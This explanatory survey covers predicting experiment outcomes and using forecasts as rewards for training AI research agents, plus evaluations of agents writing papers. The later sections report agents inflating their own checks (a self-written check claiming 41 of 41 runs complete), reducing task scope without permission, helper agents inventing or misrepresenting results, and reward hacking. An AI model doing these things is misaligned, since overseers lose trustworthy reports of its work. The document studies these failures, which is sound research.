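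A model trained on such labels learns to predict what authors will report. Reported results often match what works, but not when the baseline is weak. Using the model's forecasts to reward proposed ideas would therefore favor ideas that look good in a paper over ideas that would do well in a fair comparison.

Leaderboards partly avoid this problem, because researchers usually have a reason to report the best score they can for their own method. But methods from different papers may use different amounts of data or models of different sizes. A newer method may win because it uses a larger model, which would also make the rule of always picking the newer idea more accurate.

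Neither source contains many ideas that failed outright. Some psychology journals accept studies before anyone knows the results, in a format called Registered Reports. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in which 96% of standard papers reported a positive result, but only 44% of Registered Reports did. A model trained on published pairs has mostly seen ideas that worked at least once. A research system would use it to spot the ideas that won't work at all among an AI agent's new ideas, which haven't been selected for positive results.

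The remedy is to take labels from experiments whether or not their results were worth publishing. The 33 unpublished pairs meet this condition, but there are too few to train on. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) builds a larger set from 1,329 programs, including unfinished intermediate attempts, that two AI agents wrote for 26 machine-learning tasks. The goal is again to pick the better of two. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) also uses ideas that agents ran, but asks for the size of the change as well as its direction.

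Forecasts can be useful even when they are often wrong, because an agent can propose far more ideas than it can test. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) added a language model to a research agent to choose which candidate to run next. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could first run small pilot experiments. With either version, the agent needed about 15 hours to match what it had previously achieved in 24. The language model had no special training in forecasting, so these gains don't depend on labels from published papers.

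### Using citations as the label

Another option is to predict which of two papers will get more citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 720,341 pairs drawn from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair are matched by field and date, so always picking the newer one is almost no help. The model sees only titles and abstracts, and is trained with GRPO using a reward for choosing the paper with more citations.

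Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 82.7%, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without special training. The trained model also scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, and 88.5% at choosing which of two conference submissions reviewers had rated higher. Its advantage over the untrained model remained when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor, so the advantage didn't come only from recognizing famous authors.

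These scores don't show that the model can tell which idea works better. Citations reflect how much attention a paper receives, and a paper with an exaggerated speedup can attract many before anyone tunes the baseline properly. Tong and colleagues also note that some important papers receive few citations at first. Citation labels are available for almost any paper, including theory papers that report no benchmark scores, but they are less closely tied to experimental results.

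Tong and colleagues also used a smaller, 4-billion-weight version of this judge to provide the reward when training models to propose research ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. Three other language models preferred the trained 30-billion-weight model's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from the same small judge without any citation training, so citation training accounts for only a small part of the improvement. Nobody carried out the ideas, so it's unknown whether the preferred ones would have worked better.

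## Predicting the results of experiments and using the predictions as a reward

Many research decisions require more than knowing which of two ideas will probably work better. A researcher with sixteen possible experiments and enough compute for three has to rank all sixteen, and a model in training needs a reward for every experiment it proposes. A research world model could provide both the ranking and the reward, because it predicts the measured result of an experiment before anyone runs it.

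### From past experiments to a predicted gain

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, turned Claude Opus 5 into such a predictor by prompting alone. (This team, at Amazon, is not the one behind PaperGym or RSI-Forge.) For each prediction, the model receives:

- the environment, meaning the reference model, its data, training recipe, compute budget and evaluation
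- the proposed change, as edited code or new settings
- records of past experiments, each with its environment, its change and the measured gain or loss

It returns one number:

predicted gain = M(environment, change, records)

The prompt asks for the median, meaning the real gain is equally likely to be above or below the predicted value. In most of the environments, the gain is a drop in bits per byte, the average number of bits a language model needs to encode one byte of unseen text. If the reference scores 1.375 and the changed version 1.360, the gain is 0.015.

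In the optimizer project, the environment might be a small model trained with AdamW, and the change might be to use Muon instead. The records might show that a higher learning rate hurt the same model and that a different cooldown helped.

These records include ideas that failed, which published papers mostly leave out. Wang and colleagues also ran every experiment themselves and compared each result with a fixed reference for its environment. But a badly tuned reference would still inflate the gain from any change that happened to correct the tuning.

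The 2,653 records come from nine environments and took 171,862 H100 GPU-hours to produce. Six of the environments cover pretraining, two cover post-training in mathematics and coding, and one covers the speed of a finished model.

### How much the records help

Wang and colleagues measured how well the predictions ranked new changes using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one exactly and about 0 if the two are unrelated. For comparison, they used a nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar changes in the same records and predicts their median gain.

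| Source of the records | Environment | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5, with records | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same environment | OLMo3-100M pretraining | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| | Diffusion pretraining | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| | Mathematics distillation | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| | Reinforcement learning for code | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| | Speed of a finished model | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
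| | **Mean** | **0.51** | **0.77** | **0.56** |
| Other environments | OLMo3-100M pretraining | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| | OLMo3-190M pretraining | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| | Qwen3 pretraining | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| | Marin pretraining | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| | Nanochat pretraining | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.17 |
| | **Mean** | **0.63** | **0.73** | **0.36** |

Records from the same environment raised the mean correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other environments raised it from 0.63 to 0.73, but the 95% intervals for the improvement on OLMo3-190M and Marin include zero. All five environments in the lower half of the table also involve pretraining small, conventional language models, so the results don't show that pretraining records would help predict, say, the outcome of reinforcement learning.

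The records mattered more than the choice of language model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 models on OLMo3-100M, and the worst model with records (0.64) beat the best model without them (0.62). Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89.

Records from other environments can also mislead. One proposed change for Nanochat was a variant of the Muon optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the nearest-neighbour method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But Nanochat's reference recipe already used Muon, and the change made the model worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted, without seeing any records, that the model would get worse by 0.035. Changes with the same description can greatly improve one recipe and harm another, and matching descriptions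 doesn't distinguish the two cases. Opus 5 apparently can distinguish them to some extent, since records from other environments improved its ranking on Nanochat, while the nearest-neighbour ranking was worse than chance.

Better rankings led to better choices of experiments. Wang and colleagues had each method pick three of sixteen changes, then measured the regret, which is the gap between the best change in the pool and the best one picked. The average regret was 0.0012 bits per byte with records from other environments, 0.0025 for Opus 5 without records, and 0.0111 for random picks. Most of the improvement over random picks therefore came from the language model's existing knowledge. The records reduced regret by a further 0.0013, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.003 to 0.006 in the scores of unchanged references across random seeds. Such a predictor can help researchers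 avoid poor changes, but a single run of each change isn't enough to rank the best few reliably.

Sixteen predictions cost about $6.30, while one typical experiment costs about $127. Simulated projects on OLMo3-100M ran for eight rounds, with three experiments chosen per round. In these projects, records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and records from other environments raised it by 11.6%.

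### Predicting a program's output, or only the winner

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes Qwen3.5-4B to predict everything a program would print, including error messages, the training log and the validation score. The model was trained on about 497,000 programs that AI agents had written and run. It predicts the full output because a predicted gain doesn't explain why a program fails. An agent can use a predicted error message to repair a program it has never run.

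MLE-World's predicted output matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training. But all of these programs were for the 17 tasks used in training. On three tasks left out of training, the match rate was 53.3%, compared with 42.1% for the larger model. Familiarity with the tasks explains part of the main result. Repeating each task's usual validation score came within 5% of the true score for 55.2% of programs, while MLE-World's predictions were that close for 78.1%.

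MLE-World also outputs a confidence, the probability it assigns to its prediction of whether and how the program will crash. When confidence is low, the agent actually runs the program. It also runs any program whose predicted score is the best so far, because that program might become its final submission. These rules cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40% and left the agents' final scores about the same. The model is worst at predicting timeouts, which also waste the most time because a run that times out uses its whole time limit.

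*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent choosing between two programs only needs to predict which is better and doesn't need a predicted log. A predicted log is computed from the code and task description the agent already has, so it can't contain new evidence about which program is better, which only a real run can supply.

Lee and colleagues also show how learning to predict a whole log can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose program A gets a good score 80% of the time and program B 30% of the time. Each log also contains ten yes-or-no entries that have nothing to do with the score, and "yes" appears in 10% of A's and 90% of B's. A crude model that can learn only one rate per program, covering the score and the ten entries together, will settle on

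A: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 0.16

B: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 0.85

and will pick B every time. Real language models aren't limited to one rate, but most of a training log does concern progress messages rather than the final score.

Lee and colleagues trained their own model, ForeCritic, on 5,000 pairs of programs from the collection in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*. ForeCritic gives only the probability that each program would win, without first predicting a log. It picked the better program in 79.4% of 12,438 other pairs and in 71.5% of those where it had seen neither program, while general-purpose models scored 53 to 62%. This comparison shows that training on real results helps, but not whether skipping the predicted log does. Testing that would require a second model, trained on the same pairs, that predicts a log before it chooses.

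Lee and colleagues also tested a weak predictor, which was right on only 56% of pairs. It lowered the average scores of all three research agents it guided, in one case from 0.600 to 0.499. With ForeCritic instead, that agent scored 0.599 and finished in less than a quarter of the original time. Each figure comes from one run on each of ten tasks.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Another way to save compute is to start every run and stop the unpromising ones. Stopping all but the current leader is risky because Wen and colleagues found that two optimizers can swap ranks late in training. A forecast of the whole training curve might predict such a swap.

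In November 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this on 682 real training runs. A language model saw the first 20% of each curve together with the settings, a description and some of the code, and predicted the rest. The score is

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last observed value)

so 0 means no better than assuming that the curve stays flat, and 1 is perfect.

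GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, barely above the 0.62 of a curve-fitting program that was given no information about the experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best curve fitter scored 0.13. Opus 5 scored only 0.31 on runs that individuals had uploaded to Hugging Face, often with sparse logs.

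Past records also helped models predict loss curves. Adding the full curves of three related runs to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. Giving the models literature search and a sandbox for running code helped little.

The forecasts were poor at detecting failure. Just before a run failed, the best language models could distinguish it from a healthy one about three times in four. But when limited to one false alarm per five healthy runs, each caught fewer than half of the failures in advance.

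Zhao and colleagues then tested whether forecasts can help researchers choose better which runs to continue. In each of ten sets of pretraining runs, they continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would finish with the lowest loss. On average, the gap between that run's final loss and the lowest in its set was at most 1% of the set's range of final losses. To do as well by continuing the runs with the lowest loss so far, they would have had to continue several runs per set and use at least about 50% more compute. The forecasts gave no such advantage for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

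They also trained 72 runs of their own, half of which included a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the curve. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs. But every pair tested the same change under different settings and random seeds, so the models in effect answered only one question correctly, which was whether freezing part of the network early would hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would increase loss by 0.098, close to the measured increase of 0.116.

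### The cost of measuring every reward

Selecting experiments takes a few predictions at a time, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, worked out the cost of measuring them all. (They are a different team from the Lin and colleagues who made ARE-bench.) A modest training run might make 100 updates, each using 32 research situations with eight proposals apiece:

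100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600 proposals

Testing one proposal on a model with 486 million weights and 8 billion tokens of text takes about 45 GPU-hours:

25,600 × 45 = 1,152,000 GPU-hours

At $14.21 per hour for a B200 chip, that comes to about $16.4 million. Smaller test models reduce the cost, but not by enough. The real experiments in the study averaged about 14 GPU-hours each, and running 25,600 of them would still cost about $5 million.

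An earlier system, WMRL, replaced most of the runs with predictions. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to write machine-learning programs and had a frozen copy of the same model estimate each program's score. They write the estimate as

predicted score = real score + bias + noise

Noise in the predictions mostly cancels over many groups of attempts, but bias doesn't. If the predictor consistently overrates programs that use large neural networks, the agent will learn to write more of those programs.

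To correct for both, the software really runs the programs in about 10% of the groups. It uses the results to fit a rising curve from predicted to real scores, so if programs with a predicted 0.8 actually average 0.6, a prediction of 0.8 becomes 0.6. It also gives the measured groups more weight in each update, and raises that weight when the predictions prove less reliable. These are the results for the 9-billion-weight agent, as average percentiles on the leaderboards of real competitions:

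| Source of the reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo test tasks | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions and real runs, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Uncorrected predictions produced a weaker agent than real rewards did. Mixing in the real runs without the corrections still fell short, at 16.8 and 29.5. With the corrections, the agent did slightly better than the one trained on real runs, and its training used less than a third of the compute. There is no obvious reason for estimated rewards to beat measured ones, so it's safer to conclude that the two worked about equally well.

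Because the correction is a rising curve, it can change the gap between two predictions but can't reverse their order. If the predictor ranks a bad program above a good one, the correction can't move the good one ahead. Fixing that error would require using real runs to change the predictions themselves, as Lin and colleagues did in October 2026 with their method, LM2LM.

### Turning a forecast into a reward

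LM2LM divides the work among three models. Qwen3.8-27B proposes changes to a language model's training recipe and is the only one that learns. GPT-6 Sol uses records of real experiments in its prompt to predict how much each change would help. GPT-6 Astra writes the code for the few proposals that are actually tested.

The target models belong to eight families. Four are the usual autoregressive language models, which predict one token after another, and four are diffusion models, which fill in hidden words in a text. For each task, Qwen sees the reference recipe and up to eight earlier experiments with their results, and proposes what to try next.

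GPT-6 Sol's predicted gain becomes a reward in two steps:

r = clip(predicted gain / τ, −6, 6)

Here τ is a typical size of gain for the task, set to the larger of the variation between runs with different seeds and a measure of the spread of recent predictions. The clip function limits the result to between −6 and 6. If τ is 0.005 bits per byte, a predicted gain of 0.015 earns 3, a predicted loss of 0.010 earns −2, and a predicted gain of 0.050 earns 6 instead of 10. Tasks where large gains are common would dominate training without the division by τ, and a single absurd forecast could do so without the clipping.

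A proposal needs more than a high forecast to get a high reward. If GPT-6 Astra couldn't implement it, its reward is −6, and if it repeats an earlier experiment, it ranks below every valid proposal in its group. A proposal gets a small bonus if it makes a kind of change that few others in its group have tried.

As in Dr. GRPO, training doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so tiny prediction errors don't turn into large updates.

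The software also adds untested proposals, with their predicted gains, to the histories that Qwen reads in later training. Some of the past results in those histories are therefore predictions, but the final tests use only real results.

### Predicted value, bias and periodic real runs

Lin and colleagues describe the danger of this reward by splitting the true value of the model's proposals into two parts:

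average real reward = average predicted reward + average (real − predicted)

The last term is the bias. Training raises the predicted reward without any information about the bias, so the real reward can stay level or fall.

One proposed change to NanoChat altered the number of tokens the model processes before each update of its weights. None of the initial 100 records covered this change, and GPT-6 Sol gave it a reward of about +1.0. In real runs its reward was −1.46, so the bias was about −2.5. Each time Qwen proposed the change, training made Qwen more likely to propose it again.

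The remedy is to run some of the proposals that the predictor rates highest. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of the 96 training steps, Lin and colleagues ran 31, 38 and 31 of the top-rated proposals, spread over different tasks, and added the results to the records in GPT-6 Sol's prompt. The predictor's weights never changed. Top-rated proposals are the most useful to check because training is about to reinforce them, and because a proposal may be top-rated only because the predictor overestimated it.

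The first batch of real runs included seven proposals that used the NanoChat change, and five of them made the model worse. GPT-6 Sol then lowered the reward for the change to −1.66. The share of NanoChat proposals with the change peaked at 45% and fell to 8% by step 64. In a run with fixed records, the share rose from 30% to 79% over the same period.

The method used 200 real runs in total, including 100 for the initial records, and predicted the rewards of roughly 25,000 proposals. At the team's prices, the predictions cost less than $1,000 and the real runs about $39,000.

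### Results against GPT-6 Sol

Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on ten new tasks, which differed from the training tasks in model size or training budget. Every model made four proposals from each of 78 starting situations, and the team carried out all of them. The table gives the average real gain, in thousandths of a bit per byte for autoregressive models and hundredths of a nat per token (a similar measure of prediction error) for diffusion models.

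| Model making the proposals | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | −4.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 records in the prompt | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 records in the prompt | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 7.1 |

After training, 39% of Qwen's proposals for autoregressive models did harm, down from 70% before. The best of its four proposals also improved, from 11.4 to 23.4 on average, which had not happened in the earlier attempts to train on real results.

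A model can learn to beat GPT-6 Sol from GPT-6 Sol's own predictions, since judging a proposal is often easier than thinking of a good one, as with the frozen grader of Goel and colleagues. GPT-6 Sol might close part of the gap by making many proposals and keeping those with the best predicted gains. Lin and colleagues don't include this comparison, so some of LM2LM's lead may come from access to the predictor rather than from training.

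The lead over GPT-6 Sol on autoregressive models is also less general than the averages suggest. These are the results by family, in the same units:

| Family | Situations | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol with records | LM2LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | 5.5 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 20.2 | 29.8 | 67.6 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −1.4 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Marin | 2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 15.2 |

Qwen3 accounts for only a fifth of the situations but about 79% of LM2LM's total gain. LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol in 57% of situations and GPT-6 Sol with records in 52%. On NanoChat, it lost to GPT-6 Sol with records in all 17 situations. Without Qwen3, LM2LM still had the highest average, but by 4.4 to 3.1. The results for diffusion models are more even, and LM2LM beat both versions of GPT-6 Sol in most of those situations.

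Lin and colleagues also emphasize that LM2LM's data cost a third less than the 300 records, at $40,100 compared with $60,000. Training Qwen brought LM2LM's total to $56,100. But for autoregressive models, the 300 records didn't help GPT-6 Sol, and without them it needed no experimental data.

### Transfer to an unseen family

Lin and colleagues tested whether the skill carries over to a new model family by repeating the training without any Qwen3 tasks or records. The resulting model's proposals for Qwen3 gained 53.7 on average, about four-fifths of the 67.6 that LM2LM reached when its training included Qwen3. GPT-6 Sol's proposals gained 20.2 on average, or 21.6 when it was given records from the other families.

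This is strong transfer, but to fairly similar tasks. The Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Marin tasks use the same training text and evaluation, and the test covered 12 situations from only two Qwen3 tasks.

In the main run, LM2LM learned to propose an optimizer of Muon's type for OLMo-3, a change that may be part of what carried over. The share of OLMo-3 proposals with this change rose from 7% to 78%, and the change improved every Qwen3 model on which the team tested it. For NanoChat, where the untrained model had proposed it with bad results, the share fell to zero. LM2LM thus learned the distinction that the nearest-neighbour method missed in the Muon case. This is useful judgment about when to apply a known idea, but LM2LM did not invent a new optimizer.

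### What happens when the records stay fixed

In the study's most important experiment, Lin and colleagues removed the periodic real runs that updated GPT-6 Sol's records, leaving it with the original 100 throughout. They extended training to 128 steps and still tested the current proposals in real runs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of proposal pairs that the predictor ordered correctly, and guessing would score 0.5.

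| Measure | Fixed records, step 16 | Fixed records, step 128 | With new real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Similarity of predicted and real advantages (−1 to 1) | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.50–0.71 |
| Share of rewarded proposals that were really below their group's average | 18% | 55% | 30–36% |

With fixed records, the predictor's accuracy eventually fell below chance, so training was making the worse proposals more likely. Rad and colleagues found the same effect for verifiers that pass more bad attempts than good ones. Accuracy can fall this low because training favors proposals that the predictor overrates. Once Qwen mostly makes such proposals, the highest-rated one in a group tends to be the one the predictor overrates most.

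Pairwise accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.37, too much for chance differences between training runs to explain. At step 16 the two versions had received almost the same treatment, because the first new records came only afterward. The predictor got the direction of the advantage right for 78% of proposals in one version and 68% in the other at that step, a much smaller difference.

Lin and colleagues also tested the effect of the records separately from that of the proposals. They had GPT-6 Sol predict the gains of LM2LM's own proposals at step 128 with two sets of records. Its pairwise accuracy was 0.44 with the original records and 0.61 with the latest ones.

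Even with new real runs, the predictor has an accuracy of 0.61, so it puts about two in five pairs in the wrong order. That was enough for learning over thousands of groups, but it would be a poor basis for choosing between two expensive experiments.

The choice of real runs mattered as well. With a total of 200 in each case, the average gains on autoregressive tasks were:

| How the second 100 runs were chosen | Average gain |
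|---|---|
| Top-rated current proposals | 17.1 |
| Random experiments, added before training | 14.8 |
| Random current proposals | 10.8 |

Starting with twice as many records therefore gave most of the benefit, at least up to step 96. The collapse in the previous table happened in the version with only 100 records, and a larger fixed set might have delayed it.

Checking random current proposals did worst, partly because of one misleading record. One random run replaced part of an OLMo model's attention mechanism and happened to improve the result on its training task by 1.4%. GPT-6 Sol then began to reward this change on other tasks. By step 96, the change appeared in 53% of the proposals for unseen OLMo tasks, where it made the models worse on average. Checking top-rated proposals helps guard against such errors, because a change that the predictor overrates will probably appear in the next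 batch of real runs.

### Small models and a single measure

The models in the final tests had between 115 and 486 million weights. Like Muon's advantage over AdamW, the gains from some of the changes that LM2LM ranks highly may shrink at the sizes that companies train. Records from larger models would address this, but those runs are too expensive to collect.

Each test also covered only one step of research. A proposal could combine several changes, but the team always compared it with the same reference recipe and never built on a successful experiment. The options came mostly from a prepared library of settings and mechanisms, and the model size, data and training budget stayed fixed. Lin and colleagues say longer, end-to-end projects have yet to be tested.

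Finally, the reward measures only the prediction error at the end of training. The budget for the autoregressive models is a number of tokens, so the score does not penalize a change that makes every step slower. LM2LM could therefore learn to recommend Muon even where AdamW would reach a lower error in the same running time. Its real runs would not correct this, because they measure the same quantity that the predictor forecasts.

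## How much of real research the proxies capture

Faraday and LM2LM both improved on new tasks of the kind they had practised, but a research project involves many other kinds of work. The table divides a project into seven stages and shows what each kind of proxy rewards. "Partly" means that a decision can affect the agent's score but is not scored directly.

| Stage of research | Reproducing papers | Scoring plans | Automatic tests | Predicting results |
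|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | No | No | No | Only through forecasts of citations |
| Designing the test | Partly, when the agent scales an experiment down | Yes, on paper | Partly, through the final score | Yes, through the forecast gain of a proposed change |
| Building | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Running | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Interpreting | Partly, against the published claim | No | Rarely, with an answer key | No |
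| Abandoning a failed line | No | No | Partly, through the final score | Partly, through forecasts of which runs to stop |
| Judging when the answer suffices | No | No | No | No |

Every proxy has a fixed endpoint, such as a published figure, a list of criteria or a recorded winner, so an agent never earns a reward for deciding that its evidence is good enough. Reproduction tasks also never reward abandoning a method, because somebody has already made it work. On a task with an automatic test, an agent that drops a bad idea early has more time for a better one, but it scores no higher than an agent that was lucky with its first idea. The citation forecast of Tong and colleagues comes closest to rewarding the choice of a question, but citations measure attention.

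Models may still have the skills that the proxies miss, since they could learn them from text about research or from practice on other tasks. To find out, researchers have to give agents a whole project.

### Giving agents the question of an unpublished paper

Developers have mostly used blind peer review to grade whole projects. Sakana AI's system, The AI Scientist-v2, produced three papers for a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can cheaply submit many papers and report only the acceptances, and that a reviewer with only a few hours may not notice that a finding is wrong.

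In the shadow evaluations, published in August 2026, the graders had spent months on the same question themselves. Two groups took part, each with an unpublished paper under submission to NeurIPS 2026. One group studied the structure of the "personas" that chatbots adopt and how to control them. The other wanted a distribution-shift detector for neural networks that make predictions from tables. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives no longer resembles the data it learned from.

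Each agent was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, and had $3,000 of model credit, rented GPUs, internet access and five days to work. Both agents reached the deadline with drafts they rated below the standard for acceptance, and were then given a sixth day. An agent could ask a copy of its model to review the paper as a conference referee would, and could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

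The agents did the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. A human had to fix only one fault, a bug in OpenClaw. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

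The papers' authors nevertheless rejected both results:

| Criterion | Personas | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Clarity | 1/4 | 2/4 |
| Significance | 2/4 | 2/4 |
| Originality | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| Overall | 2/6 | 1/6 |

The lowest possible overall mark is 1. The authors did find a few minor results interesting. For example, one agent found that training a chatbot only on the style of harmful answers didn't make it misbehave more broadly.

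### Where the two projects went wrong

Both groups found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents ran into trouble when those hypotheses did badly in a first test. Kirgis and colleagues identify five failures from the agents' logs.

The agents had poor judgment about what publishable research requires. They dropped ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, then presented the weak negative results as findings. In the distribution-shift project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the network and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

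The agents also responded uncreatively to criticism. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, they never recommended acceptance when reviewing their own work, and they raised many of the objections the human graders later made. They responded to these objections by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiment.

The failure to backtrack did the most harm. The distribution-shift agent considered six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours and never tried another, though it had more than four days left. It could have started a copy of itself with no memory of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used copies this way.

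Poor awareness of resources made this worse. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Other agents also stop when more work would raise their score. On PostTrainBench, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time limit.

Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. Both agents were told to get a paid review, but only one did.

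The first three failures fall mostly in the last two rows of the table, where the proxies offer little or no reward. Scoring plans would probably not have helped much, since the agents' initial ideas were already good. The agents needed practice at deciding what to do after a disappointing result, which they can't get from plans that are never carried out.

The AI reviews might provide a reward for that practice. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reviewer that reliably recognized good research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The agents' self-reviews did find real faults, but both papers were bad, so the reviews may have been negative about everything. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool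 can't be trusted on its own. Training a model on its verdicts would reward papers like those early drafts.

### How much two papers can show

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found and used a real dataset with a distribution shift, a clear improvement, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one at scale.

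The failures are therefore not specific to one model or scaffold, though a better scaffold might prevent some of them. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a *Nature* news story, mentions an expert who thinks the system had too few guardrails. After two pilot runs, the team had Claude Fable 5 rewrite the scaffold to prevent the failures they had seen, but Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example.

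With only two papers, the marks alone are weak evidence of the agents' success rate. An agent that could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, the collaborators' median forecast, would still fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). How far the papers fell short of acceptable is more informative, as is the fact that the same failures appeared in all five runs, including the pilots.

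The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Harsher grading can't explain the excess pages or the hand-picked data. The agents also had far less time than the authors and had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have led one of them to write up a negative result. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

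Newer models have since overtaken the ones the team tested. The team plans to repeat the evaluations on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, although Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) still described the repeat evaluations as a plan on November 10, 2026.

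### Newer agents on open scientific problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of newer models, mostly in natural science. Ten scientists with ties to US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own papers. The 15 problems come from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and three concern machine learning for science. About half are exploratory, such as finding the conditions under which a theory stops predicting a simulation correctly.

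The scientists also wrote down the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents received these conditions along with the original paper, its code and its data, and had no time limit. The agents didn't have to choose the question or guess the standard, so the test is easier than a shadow evaluation in both respects.

Nine agents each attempted all 15 problems, and none of the 135 submissions met every condition. Here are the results for five of the agents:

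| Agent | Submissions that passed the integrity check | Integrity criteria met | Other criteria met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 65.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 15 | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% |

Strict scoring partly explains the complete failure. One unmet criterion is enough to fail a submission, and 128 submissions lacked a required file or record, such as a time-stamped plan. If meeting 90% of the scientists' success conditions were enough, GPT-6 Astra would have passed that part on four of 15 problems. But missing files and records don't explain all the failures, because 83 submissions missed a scientific target. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge and may have favored its own work.

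Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but wrote it down as a limitation or settled for a poorer solution. In 21, it reduced the scope of the task without permission.

A test written by the agent it is meant to check can repeat that agent's mistakes. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch program left out four of the planned runs. The agent then wrote a program to check whether everything had finished, and took the list of runs from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on that report in later reviews.

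The two studies' findings on honesty seem to conflict. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking by Opus 4.8, whose agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Yet all 15 of its submissions in Lee and colleagues' study failed the integrity check. This is partly because the check covers carelessness as well as deception, and its most common finding was a mismatch between a paper and its code. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five results that the helpers had invented or misrepresented.

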